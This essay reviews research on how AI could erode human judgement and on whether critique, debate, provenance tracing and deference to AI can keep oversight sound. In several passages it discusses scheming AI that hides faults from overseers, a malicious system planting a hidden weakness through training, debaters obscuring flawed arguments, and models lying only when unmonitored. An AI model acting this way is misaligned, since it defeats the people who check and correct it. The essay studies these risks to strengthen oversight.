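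They find a partial precedent in states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. A state that lived on taxing AI profits could be in the same position. Even if it shared the money out, citizens would depend on the state for their income and would have lost the bargaining power that came from funding it. Trying to repair the economy through politics could therefore weaken people's influence over politics.

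All of this could happen without any AI system pursuing a hidden aim. Each could do its job as requested while society drifted away from what people want. Competition would drive the drift, just as it drives reliance on AI. People might even become richer as their influence shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer reliably afford land, energy or food.

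Loss of understanding contributes to this. Laws could become too complex for citizens to understand without AI, and AI systems could select and interpret most of the news people see. Societies also need time to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness people slowly developed towards spam and addictive social media. AI could produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that some of the harm may be hard even to recognise in advance.

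But Kulveit and colleagues define the catastrophe as people's inability to command resources or influence outcomes. In principle, a population could understand its decline perfectly and still be unable to stop it. For example, an accurate report on the labour market does not restore the bargaining power of a worker whom AI has replaced. A badly misinformed population, meanwhile, keeps some power for as long as the economy needs its labour. Kulveit and colleagues therefore support the standalone view's claim that obedient AI does not guarantee safety, but they give much weaker support to its claim that losing the ability to find out the truth is itself the disaster.

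### The accumulative account

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

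Kasirzadeh's main illustration is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights have been getting worse for years. Part of the trouble is what Kasirzadeh calls epistemic insecurity, in which fabricated documents look the same as authentic ones and even a message from a friend may be fake. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

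The power in this story would fail even if people could still tell truth from falsehood, but they would probably restore it sooner and fight less in the meantime. Epistemic decline is therefore a multiplier here. Kasirzadeh's account gives little support to the view that it is a catastrophe in itself, although both describe slow damage. Kasirzadeh also wrote *AI Epistemic Risks* with twenty-nine other researchers, and that paper similarly connects epistemic resilience to other dangers.

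Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future, and replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains almost everywhere. The example shows how quickly trouble can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered. Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and proposes monitoring and computer simulations to look for critical thresholds. Without results from such work, the 2040 scenario describes a possible route to collapse but not how likely it is.

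*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups the accumulative account and gradual disempowerment together as "gradual loss of control". The label fits Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment better than Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, because the people in Kasirzadeh's blackout have lost the power grid and their trust in each other, but not necessarily the ability to correct their AI. The paper's pathway based on gradual disempowerment consists mainly of lost jobs and income, and lost knowledge is not central to it.

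*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions whether AI would keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence, as it says both accounts assume. Advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and investors, and a society that was losing touch with reality might struggle to maintain them. The decline could then slow the technology that was causing it. This effect would be much weaker if AI systems had already taken over the factories and power stations, as they might have in the later stages that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

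### The direct path as a product

Writing the direct path as a multiplication makes it easier to compare with its rivals:

P(loss of control) = P(serious misalignment) × P(it goes unnoticed) × P(people cannot then correct it)

Each chance is conditional on the earlier events having happened. The last, for example, is the chance that correction fails when people have overlooked serious misalignment for some time. Suppose there is a 10% chance of serious misalignment, a 20% chance that people overlook it and a 50% chance that they then cannot correct it. The chance that all three happen is 1%. If epistemic decline raises the second chance to 60% and the third to 80%, the combined chance is 4.8%. These numbers, like the others in this part, are invented.

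The result cannot exceed the chance of serious misalignment. Someone who puts that chance at 1% should put the direct path at 1% or less, however badly human judgement declines. In this example, cutting the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 2% would cancel out the effect of the decline. The cut would have to be larger if hasty approvals feed back into training, as Mitchell and colleagues fear.

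The product also leaves out misalignment that people notice promptly but can't correct. If this happened in 5% of promptly noticed cases, it would add 0.4 percentage points to the original 1%.

On the multiplier view, a modest effect on several dangers can matter about as much as a large effect on one. Suppose that pandemics, war and AI misuse each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so that the chance of at least one is about 5.9%. If epistemic decline multiplies each risk by 1.5, to 3%, the total rises to about 8.7%. That adds nearly three percentage points, compared with nearly four on the direct path, where the decline multiplies the risk of loss of control by 4.8.

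| Situation | Loss of control, on the direct path | Other catastrophes, on the multiplier view | Standalone view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement holds up | 1% | 5.9% | No catastrophe |
| Judgement declines everywhere | 4.8% | 8.7% | Catastrophe |
| Judgement declines everywhere, but AI is never misaligned | 0% | 8.7% | Catastrophe |
| Only AI overseers' judgement declines | 4.8% | Little more than 5.9% | No catastrophe |
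| Everyone's judgement declines except AI overseers' | About 1% | About 8.7% | Catastrophe |

If there is no misalignment, the direct path disappears and the other two views are unaffected. The last two rows matter more in practice, because they show that the views are about different people. The direct path could require poor judgement only among a few thousand reviewers, researchers and regulators, even if the general public remained well informed. On the standalone view, the disaster could happen even if those few thousand had excellent judgement.

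Each view implies different priorities. Someone mainly worried about the direct path would first protect the training and independence of the people who check AI, and the practical means of switching it off. On the multiplier view, the priority is institutions that deal with many kinds of emergency, such as health agencies, courts and the press. Hadshar told Qureshi that journalists and the Supreme Court may be more important checks on power than the public as a whole, so it matters how they will get their information in ten or twenty years. On the standalone view, the priority is the wider public, who need an education that leaves them able to test what they hear and enough independent sources to test it against.

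Some measures serve all of these aims, but others advance one and set back another. A laboratory that hired the country's best investigators to inspect its AI systems might make loss of control less likely while leaving newspapers and public bodies short of investigators. Hadshar also warns that an AI tool that helps citizens coordinate could help people planning a coup.

### Rivals or stages of one process

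The direct path is compatible with the multiplier view. It can be read as the claim that epistemic decline multiplies one danger among many, misaligned AI, by an unusually large amount. There is some reason to think it does. Human judgement is only one defence against a virus, alongside vaccines and hospitals, but on the direct path it is the main way of keeping AI under control. Unlike a virus, a scheming AI system might also learn what its overseers fail to check.

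The standalone view concerns a later stage of the same decline, when a society can no longer correct its own beliefs. Someone could accept all three views and expect a country to suffer slower emergency responses first, then a greater danger of losing control of AI, and finally a permanent inability to discover its mistakes. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models something like this last stage. As people in the model depend more on AI, its measures of human and machine performance fall together, and the system increasingly reinforces its own output instead of tracking the outside world. The model shows that such an end state is coherent, but whether real societies are heading there depends on how closely they match its assumptions.

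People still disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. In one hypothetical case, every citizen has an obedient AI adviser that is almost always right, and after fifty years nobody can check its answers. Epidemics are rare and short because people get good advice and follow it. Under the multiplier view this is an improvement, and the direct path is no cause for alarm if the adviser really is aligned. Supporters of the standalone view have to decide whether people who hold true beliefs only because a machine told them can still "find out what is true". If they can, the standalone view applies only where AI misleads people or leaves them unable to settle their disagreements. If they can't, the view is partly a claim about what makes a human life go well, which no experiment could confirm or refute.

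Permanence matters to the standalone view as well. Ord's examples of existential catastrophe that fall short of extinction include a worldwide totalitarian regime that people can never escape. A permanent loss of the ability to find out the truth might belong in the same category, but a loss that people recovered from after fifty years would not. Qureshi suggested to Hadshar that oppressive regimes have always fallen eventually. Hadshar answered that rivals conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, and that a single world power would have no rivals. The same may be true of beliefs. People in one country can discover an error by noticing that people elsewhere think differently, and they would lose this chance if the whole world relied on very similar AI systems.

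Much of the rest can be tested. Researchers could put public agencies with similar budgets but different degrees of reliance on AI through the same simulated emergencies, such as an outbreak, a cyberattack and a border crisis, and add an exercise in which an AI system conceals a fault. If the more reliant agencies did worse at everything, the multiplier view would gain support. If they handled the emergencies well but missed the concealed fault, the direct path would seem more urgent. Simulations would be more informative than simply comparing countries, because countries that respond badly to emergencies often also have less money or more corruption.

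Separating lost knowledge from lost influence would take different data. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Researchers could compare these figures with regular tests of how well citizens understand public affairs. If people lost influence just as fast in well-informed countries as in badly informed ones, epistemic decline would probably not be the main cause, and better information alone would not restore their influence.

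## The case that AI can make people better overseers

AI gives human reviewers more work to check, but it can also help them check it. In its strongest form, the optimistic view is that this help grows along with the work. A company that can afford a thousand agents to write code can afford a few hundred to inspect it, and a model that writes better code can usually find more faults in code too. An engineer might then catch fewer bugs alone than in 2024, but more with AI help. As long as that help is available and sound, oversight depends on what the engineer and the AI catch together.

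Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. In the earlier worked example, poor checking let 40 of 100 serious flaws through. If an AI critic found half of the flaws that reviewers missed, and a second critic found half of the rest, only ten would get through, the same number as before the checking got worse. But the second critic would help this much only if its blind spots differed from the first's. Two copies of one model are likely to make correlated errors, which tend to occur together because their sources share data, training or assumptions.

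### Is checking easier than producing?

Cheap AI labour is of little use if checking the work takes as much effort and skill as doing it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking usually takes far less. For example, football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. His most relevant example is academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and because committees can agree on a mistake.

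In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, and of tasks that aren't. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check, but adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. People at the refund company could do the difficult judging once, by writing two hundred test cases with the right payment for each, and then run every later change against those cases in seconds.

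Leike's principle also has exceptions, and the most worrying involve someone who wants the review to fail. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it. Reviewers also can't test code by running it if that might be dangerous. Leike concedes that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

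Researchers disagree about how hard it is to verify even ordinary code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that coding agents can now generate complex solutions easily and that reliably verifying those solutions has become the harder problem, the reverse of the old intuition. It also argues that every automatic check only approximates what people want, and that training widens the gap. But Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, found that OpenAI's AI code reviewer could catch a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code. Their test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not count any that everyone had missed.

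Both findings can be true, because one failed case is enough to show that a change is faulty, while showing that it does what people wanted requires a reviewer to rule out every way it might not.

### How critique works

Suppose a second model reads the refund change and reports that a customer who cancels twice within a minute receives two refunds. The engineer can now cancel a test order twice and see what happens, instead of searching several thousand lines for anything that might be wrong. Leike likewise argues in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that deciding whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Their models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead.

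A critic that raises too many false alarms wastes the attention it is meant to save. Trębacz and colleagues therefore judge each comment by its expected benefit:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a review comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with an 80% chance of being right then saves 41 minutes on average, while one with a 10% chance loses eight. OpenAI therefore tuned its AI code reviewer to comment less often and be right more often, even though it would miss some bugs. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company.

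The same setting could be a poor one for finding misalignment, where a missed warning might do far more harm than a lost hour. A critique that reports no problems is also weak evidence that there are none. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge that they could not or did not put into their critiques. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

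### How debate works

A critique may contain a mistake that a person can't see, and so may the reply to it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting the exchange continue. Two models each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The developer uses the verdicts as rewards in training, and the finished model can answer questions without a debate.

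Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, follow a dispute about a large code change down to something a person can check:

1. The reviewing model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coding model traces the function on that input, step by step, to defend the value.
3. The reviewer challenges a single step, in which the function calls a library (ready-made code from elsewhere), and claims that the library behaves differently.
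4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the code change. So if debate works as intended, overseers would need much less skill than they would to review the whole change alone.

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how fast a debate can narrow. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must then say how many primes are in each half of the range. If her two counts add up to 26, at least one is wrong. The other debater, Bob, points to a wrong half, and Alice must split that half in the same way. After at most seven rounds they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 91, and the judge only has to check that 91 is 7 × 13. A range of a trillion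 numbers would take about 40 rounds.

In symbols, a judge H who checks one argument x about a question q can settle questions of the form

∃x H(q, x)

which means that some argument passes the check. A two-turn debate can settle

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that Alice has an argument that survives every reply y open to Bob. Further turns add further layers. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play and enough turns, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

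Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is clearly true in the prime example, because a false total always leaves a false part for Bob to find, but it is less certain elsewhere. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will favour arguments for what they already believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a model might sincerely believe the wrong answer and argue for it just as well as its opponent argues for the right one. If both models had learned the same error, neither would challenge it.

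A dishonest debater can also split an easy question into parts so difficult that its opponent can't find the flawed one, even when both know there is a flaw somewhere. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has come up in experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy in which the opponent, Bob, estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the flaw. The debater, Alice, then has to show that one of his estimates is too high or too low. If Alice has buried a flaw that neither of them can locate, Bob can give low probabilities and Alice can't show which is unreasonable. However, Alice will also lose with some sound arguments, if their conclusions depend on tiny differences in the probabilities.

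*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) doesn't assume that either model is truthful. In one example, a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. The method applies if the verdict rests on many small judgements and wouldn't change if a small share of them, ε, came out differently. A false verdict then requires more than that share to be wrong, so an overseer can check a random sample. If ε is 5%, 60 checks of a false verdict would find at least one wrong judgement about 95% of the time. The overseer also restores the model to a saved state before each question, so that it can't fit its answer to earlier questions. The method would save the overseer little work if one memo among 10,000 documents decided the case.

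### Splitting a task into parts

Debate follows one line of argument to its end, while amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in the same year, divides the whole question into smaller ones. An engineer who can't say whether the refund change is safe to release might ask whether it pays the right amounts, whether anyone can claim twice, and what happens if the bank is offline. An AI system answers the smaller questions, after splitting any that are still too hard, and the engineer combines the answers. The developer then trains the system on the original question and the combined answer. People don't have time to do this for every question, so the developer also trains models to imitate how people split questions and combine answers.

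Breaking a task into smaller questions works only if somebody thinks of the right ones. Irving and colleagues think debate has an advantage here, because an opponent has a reason to find the question that a person would overlook. Errors also accumulate across the parts. If a task has 100 parts and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. Parts that are each correct can also fail when combined, as when one piece of code reports refunds in pounds and another reads them as pence.

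OpenAI's code reviewer uses a simple form of critique in everyday work, but the more elaborate methods have mostly stayed in research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence on whether these protocols make human judges more accurate comes mainly from experiments.

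### Tracing where a claim came from

Much checking is clerical work that people skip because it takes too long. In the imagined outbreak described earlier, officials trusted an estimate of the death rate because they had seen it in ten places. An AI system could follow each report to its source, check whether the source contains the number, then do the same for that source. The officials would soon learn that all ten reports lead back to one AI-written summary. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* (2026) calls this provenance tracing, and describes a tool that would let anyone who sees a claim look up its origin and how robust it is.

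One reader, commenting on another Forethought essay, *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* (2026), argues that AI will help less by having new insights than by making far more of this clerical work possible. A safety assessor could use AI to trace a claim in a developer's summary back to the test logs, but not where the developer withheld the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of what METR saw. Even when the evidence is available, tracing a claim shows only who first made it and on what basis. The assessor still has to judge whether that basis is good enough.

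### Mathematics in 2026

The clearest case of people checking a result they could not easily have produced came in July 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture. The problem dates from 1939 (Fortune, 2026) and concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be undone close to any given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone, so no two inputs give the same output.

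The counterexample is this map:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer algebra program can confirm at once. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. For the second input, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

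Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), counts roughly 1,300 equations that must all hold, against 120 adjustable coefficients in a general polynomial of the same degree. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. Checking was easy because the whole counterexample fitted into one social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains. People could check it without trusting the model or knowing how it had arrived at the map.

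Most proofs are much longer, and mathematicians can check those with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that tests every step against fixed logical rules. If a proof passes, it doesn't matter whether a professor or a scheming AI system wrote it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified Alpöge's map in Isabelle on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

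People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose the refund company gets a machine-checked proof that no refund exceeds the original payment. Code that refunds the full amount twice could satisfy this, since neither refund is larger than the payment, and so could code that never refunds anyone. The proof would be correct, but someone who understands refunds would have to notice that the company had asked for the wrong thing.

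A claim like "this model is honest" is much harder to check than either kind of mathematical result. One clear lie would refute it, just as one map refuted the conjecture, and AI systems can easily search for lies. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, describes how one AI agent puts a model into scenarios such as an imminent shutdown and tries to make it misbehave, while another model judges the result. But a search that finds no lies doesn't establish honesty. The model might lie in a situation nobody tried, or only when it can tell that nobody is checking.

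A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases because its terms have exact definitions. But honesty has no agreed formal definition, and researchers can't yet derive everything a model might do from the billions of numbers inside it. Leike reports little progress on such "hard fuzzy tasks" despite much work on them in 2025, and adds that many current alignment methods rely on people still being able to read and understand what models produce.

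### Whether early gains would last

Tools for critique and tracing would be only one of AI's influences on people's judgement, and others could work against them. In an essay on the subject, Forethought divides the possibilities into the good (tools that help people find out what is true), the bad (a world that becomes more confusing without anyone intending it) and the ugly (deliberate manipulation). Forethought takes no firm view on which will dominate, and mainly argues that early gains or losses tend to reinforce themselves, so society could end up far better or far worse at finding the truth than it has ever been.

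Good tools and information help people recognise what else would improve their reasoning. A safety team can use a reliable AI critic to test the next one, but a team with an unreliable critic may never discover its flaws. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution as an example of improvement leading to further improvement, and cults that cut members off from sceptical relatives as an example of decline leading to further decline. AI adds more feedback loops, because developers train new models partly on text written by older ones, and early products shape what users expect and will pay for.

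In the past, two things have usually kept such loops in check. First, pushing in either direction takes human effort. Well-informed people see less need to guard against decline, while someone who spreads falsehoods needs willing helpers and tends to find fewer of them, and more opponents, as the distortion grows. Second, people adapt. Liars become more sophisticated as people get better at spotting them, and people who have lost trust in their sources invent new ways to test claims. Forethought thinks AI could weaken both checks, because automated labour doesn't have to be persuaded, and institutions adapt at human speed while AI changes their surroundings much faster.

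An example with invented numbers shows why this would matter. If an early advantage or disadvantage tends to grow by 10% a year and correction removes 15%, it shrinks by 5% a year and eventually fades. If it still tends to grow by 10% but AI halves the correction to 7.5%, it grows by 2.5% a year instead.

Forethought doesn't estimate the real rates. Its historical examples show that such loops exist, but not how often they overcome correction, and many cults never spread far. Forethought also recognises limits on both improvement and decline. Some uncertainty is irreducible, and people can still compare what they hear with the physical world or with what people say in other countries, though Forethought worries that AI could make those comparisons harder.

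Some tools may stay useful even as people try to get around them. Politicians might respond to software that highlights manipulative language by choosing subtler words, but Forethought considers provenance hard to fake. Its *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) adds that, as AI automates more research and development, anyone willing to pay for enough computing power will be able to build strong tools of this kind quickly. A laboratory could therefore spend some of its computing power on better critics before it releases the agents whose work they will check.

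## The case for relying on AI judgement once it has earned trust

With critics, debates and tracing tools, a person still makes the final judgement. Some safety researchers expect this to end, and think it should. In their view, human judgement has to keep pace with AI only until people can establish that certain AI systems are trustworthy. After that, people should turn to deference, which means accepting an AI system's judgement in place of their own.

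Most people already defer to surgeons and pilots. Deferring to AI about AI safety goes further, because the systems would also decide how to build their own successors.

### Full and partial deference

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, gives a detailed version of this view. Under full deference, AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as a reckless rival, and make the strategic decisions. If they were badly misaligned, people would have no reliable way to stop them. Greenblatt wants the systems to remain corrigible, meaning they accept correction and shutdown from the people responsible for them. People could still correct the systems, but only because the systems allowed it. This arrangement is very close to loss of control as defined earlier, and whether it ends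 badly depends on the systems' goals and judgement.

Partial deference covers everything short of full deference. A laboratory might let AI interpret its experiments while people keep control of strategy, or it might keep safeguards that would stop a clumsy misaligned system but not a clever one. Greenblatt expects partial deference to come well before full deference.

Greenblatt thinks developers will find it increasingly hard to refuse to defer to AI systems. Systems only as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast, so one could do two and a half years of human work in a month. A developer whose staff checked every step would fall behind competitors that didn't. He adds that once systems are capable enough, safeguards that assume the worst about them stop working. The argument about speed depends on competition, so an enforceable agreement to slow down would weaken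 it. Greenblatt would much prefer to gain time, and says that deferring in a rush carries huge risks.

Before anyone defers to AI systems, the systems must not be scheming, because a scheming system would try to look good on every other test. They must also make an honest effort at work that nobody can check, which Greenblatt calls broad alignment. They need wisdom, meaning the ability to form sound views where feedback is poor or absent, and they need to be good at conceptual research and strategy as well as at coding. Companies have commercial reasons to develop some of these qualities, but much less reason to develop good judgement on questions whose answers customers can't check.

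Greenblatt's target is AI systems with roughly the judgement of the best human experts, which he hopes would then improve themselves. If they are good enough to make their successors wiser and better aligned, the remaining faults shrink with each generation. He calls the range of starting points where this happens the "Basin of Good Deference". Outside it, the faults could grow. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. Given a good start, he tentatively puts the chance that the systems would manage the risks at over 90%, even with only about a month's lead over less careful developers. But getting that good start is most of the difficulty, and he largely treats preventing scheming as a separate problem.

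### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, distinguishes between handing over trust to an AI system and handing over decisions, which people often confuse. People hand over trust when the system could seriously harm them if it chose to, and they rely on it not to. They hand over decisions when the system in practice decides what happens, even if a person still signs off.

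The refund engineer hands over trust by running the agent's code, where the agent could have hidden a security hole that the engineer would never find. The engineer hands over decisions by accepting whatever design the agent suggests. Either can happen without the other. One company might let AI set its refund policy on a system that staff can switch off and restore within minutes. Another might have AI write all its security software while managers still make every business decision.

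Kokotajlo expects developers to trust AI systems too early but wait too long to let them make decisions. AI systems might get unrestricted access to their own data centres while people still approve choices that the systems would make better. Those approvals would slow the work down without making anyone much safer.

It is hard to say exactly when people have handed their trust to an AI system. Shareholders depend on employees who could ruin the company if they all acted together, yet few people would say that the shareholders have handed over their trust. Pay, the law and colleagues who would report wrongdoing do much to deter employees from causing harm. It may therefore be more useful to ask how many independent checks remain on an AI system than to try to identify when the handover happens.

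Greenblatt favours deferring to AI systems early, when they are only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker systems are probably less likely to scheme and worse at hiding it, so tests of them are more reliable. Deferring early also saves time. If a developer is six months ahead of its rivals and spends five months training a stronger model, it has one month left for testing the model and for any safety work the model might do. Greenblatt worries that developers will train the stronger model anyway, because that sounds less alarming than deferring to an existing one.

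The argument depends on a careful developer being in the lead and spending the extra time on safety. It also gives little weight to the chance that in six months a rival has a setback or governments agree to a pause. A developer that had already deferred to a scheming system could no longer benefit from either. No one has established, moreover, that scheming becomes more common as models grow.

### Can poor judges train a good one?

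Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that people in the field should aim to make themselves replaceable by building AI systems that can safely take over the remaining research, including building and checking the next systems. In his view, the researchers don't need to work out how to align a superintelligence themselves.

Clymer asks only whether AI replacements would be at least as safe as human overseers, who leak secrets, make mistakes and approve things when they are tired. The replacements would have to match human experts at the relevant skills, which he thinks ordinary testing can show. They would also have to keep behaving as they did in the tests, which is harder to establish. Developers could look for evidence that a system is not faking its good behaviour, have AI systems watch one another so that none could misbehave without difficult coordination, or reward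 them for reporting misconduct. They could also have AI systems do the equivalent of several years' research, under supervision, on whether a handover is wise. If people sampled that work and found it sound, a few more months of human effort would be unlikely to change the answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans, asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. He imagined a foundation that wrongly expects powerful AI to be decades away. It holds an essay contest to find its mistakes, and the judges give the prize to whoever says the danger is even smaller than they thought. An AI trained on those judges' verdicts would learn to reassure them. A more capable AI would not solve the problem, because it would be better at finding what the judges like.

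Clymer agreed that training on verdicts would fail in this way, but proposed an alternative. Suppose developers could build an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months. Copies of that AI could build and check one that simulates six months of work, copies of the new AI could do the same for twelve months, and so on, reaching 64 years after eight doublings. Because each step is small, a sudden change in behaviour would suggest that the new system had been faking.

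Small errors could still add up. If each doubling had an independent 5% chance of going wrong unnoticed, the whole chain would succeed about 66% of the time. Clymer replies that faithful copies would look for such errors and repair them, so the errors need not accumulate. Other critics doubted that many short stretches of thought can replace one long one, since some problems need a single mind to consider all the parts together. In response, Clymer said the chain was only an illustration. He expects developers to train systems mainly on tasks with checkable answers, then adjust them for harder tasks by judging how the systems revise their conclusions. Human judges would reward a system for responding to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable humans do, not for agreeing with the judges.

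Rewarding careful reasoning is better than rewarding conclusions, because the foundation's judges might recognise careful reasoning about an election or a drug trial even if they were very wrong about AI. Greenblatt suggests testing reasoning by giving AI systems only the information available at some past date and seeing which habits of reasoning would have led to the right predictions. But somebody still has to decide whether success on such questions carries over to alignment, where nobody can look up the answer.

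The discussion stalled on scheming. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to simulate a first-rate researcher would already be dangerous. Clymer agreed that it might be and said that preventing this was the main job left for humans. Another critic asked what developers should do when they catch a system scheming, since training it to stop may only teach it to hide its scheming. Clymer proposed training against one detector and checking the result with another. The critic replied that if the second detector found nothing, the scheming might have stopped or both detectors might now be missing it.

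Yudkowsky's objection therefore defeats the simplest plan, in which people grade an AI's alignment arguments and train it on the grades, but it does not show that every route fails. Clymer's route instead requires people to detect faking and recognise good reasoning, which may well be easier than judging alignment arguments. But nobody in the exchange showed that people can detect faking reliably, and until they can, a handover would mean trusting the AI without good evidence that it isn't faking.

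### When deference is rational

Philosophers were asking when to defer to experts long before AI. One answer, called preemptionism, is that a better judge's verdict should replace your own reasons altogether. Suppose a doctor correctly judges whether a scan shows a tumour 80% of the time, an AI system does so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right about 83% of the time, so a doctor who regularly overruled it would make more mistakes than one who never did.

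Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this for AI. An impressive record can make a system seem infallible, and a system that gives no reasons leaves the doctor with nothing to reason from. Lange says people should treat an AI's output as strong evidence to combine with their own. They should defer by default, except when the question falls outside the area where the system has been validated, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or they have relevant information that the system probably didn't consider.

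Few current systems meet Lange's conditions for authority, although some narrow medical imaging tools come close. His account also depends on people keeping some skill, because a doctor who has forgotten how to read scans can't tell when one of the four situations has arisen. Lange expects the account to keep experts in practice for this reason, but it may do so less than he hopes, because people who are told to stay alert don't always manage it. The account suits partial deference much better than full deference, under which no human would be able to check for the four situations.

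The mathematics of delegation leads to a similar divide. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, start from a theorem that Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021. It applies to a person and an AI that want the same things and face the same decisions. The person should be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if they totally trust the AI's beliefs, which means that

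E_person[ X | E_AI(X) ≥ t ] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. In words, whenever the person learns that the AI expects X to be at least t, the person must expect the same.

Trust in an AI is not total if there is even one decision that should not be left to it. Suppose a manager thinks a fraud filter saves $80,000 on average when the AI expects it to save at least $100,000. If the filter costs $100,000, the AI will buy it in exactly the cases where the manager expects to lose $20,000. The manager should make that decision instead of the AI, even if the AI is better at every other one.

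Herrmann and colleagues prove that the requirement is even stricter if the AI might also want different things from the person. The AI would have to share every preference between two actions that the person would have after learning exactly what the AI believed and valued. Both results assume perfectly rational agents, which neither people nor current AI systems are. Herrmann and colleagues expect real systems to be harder to trust.

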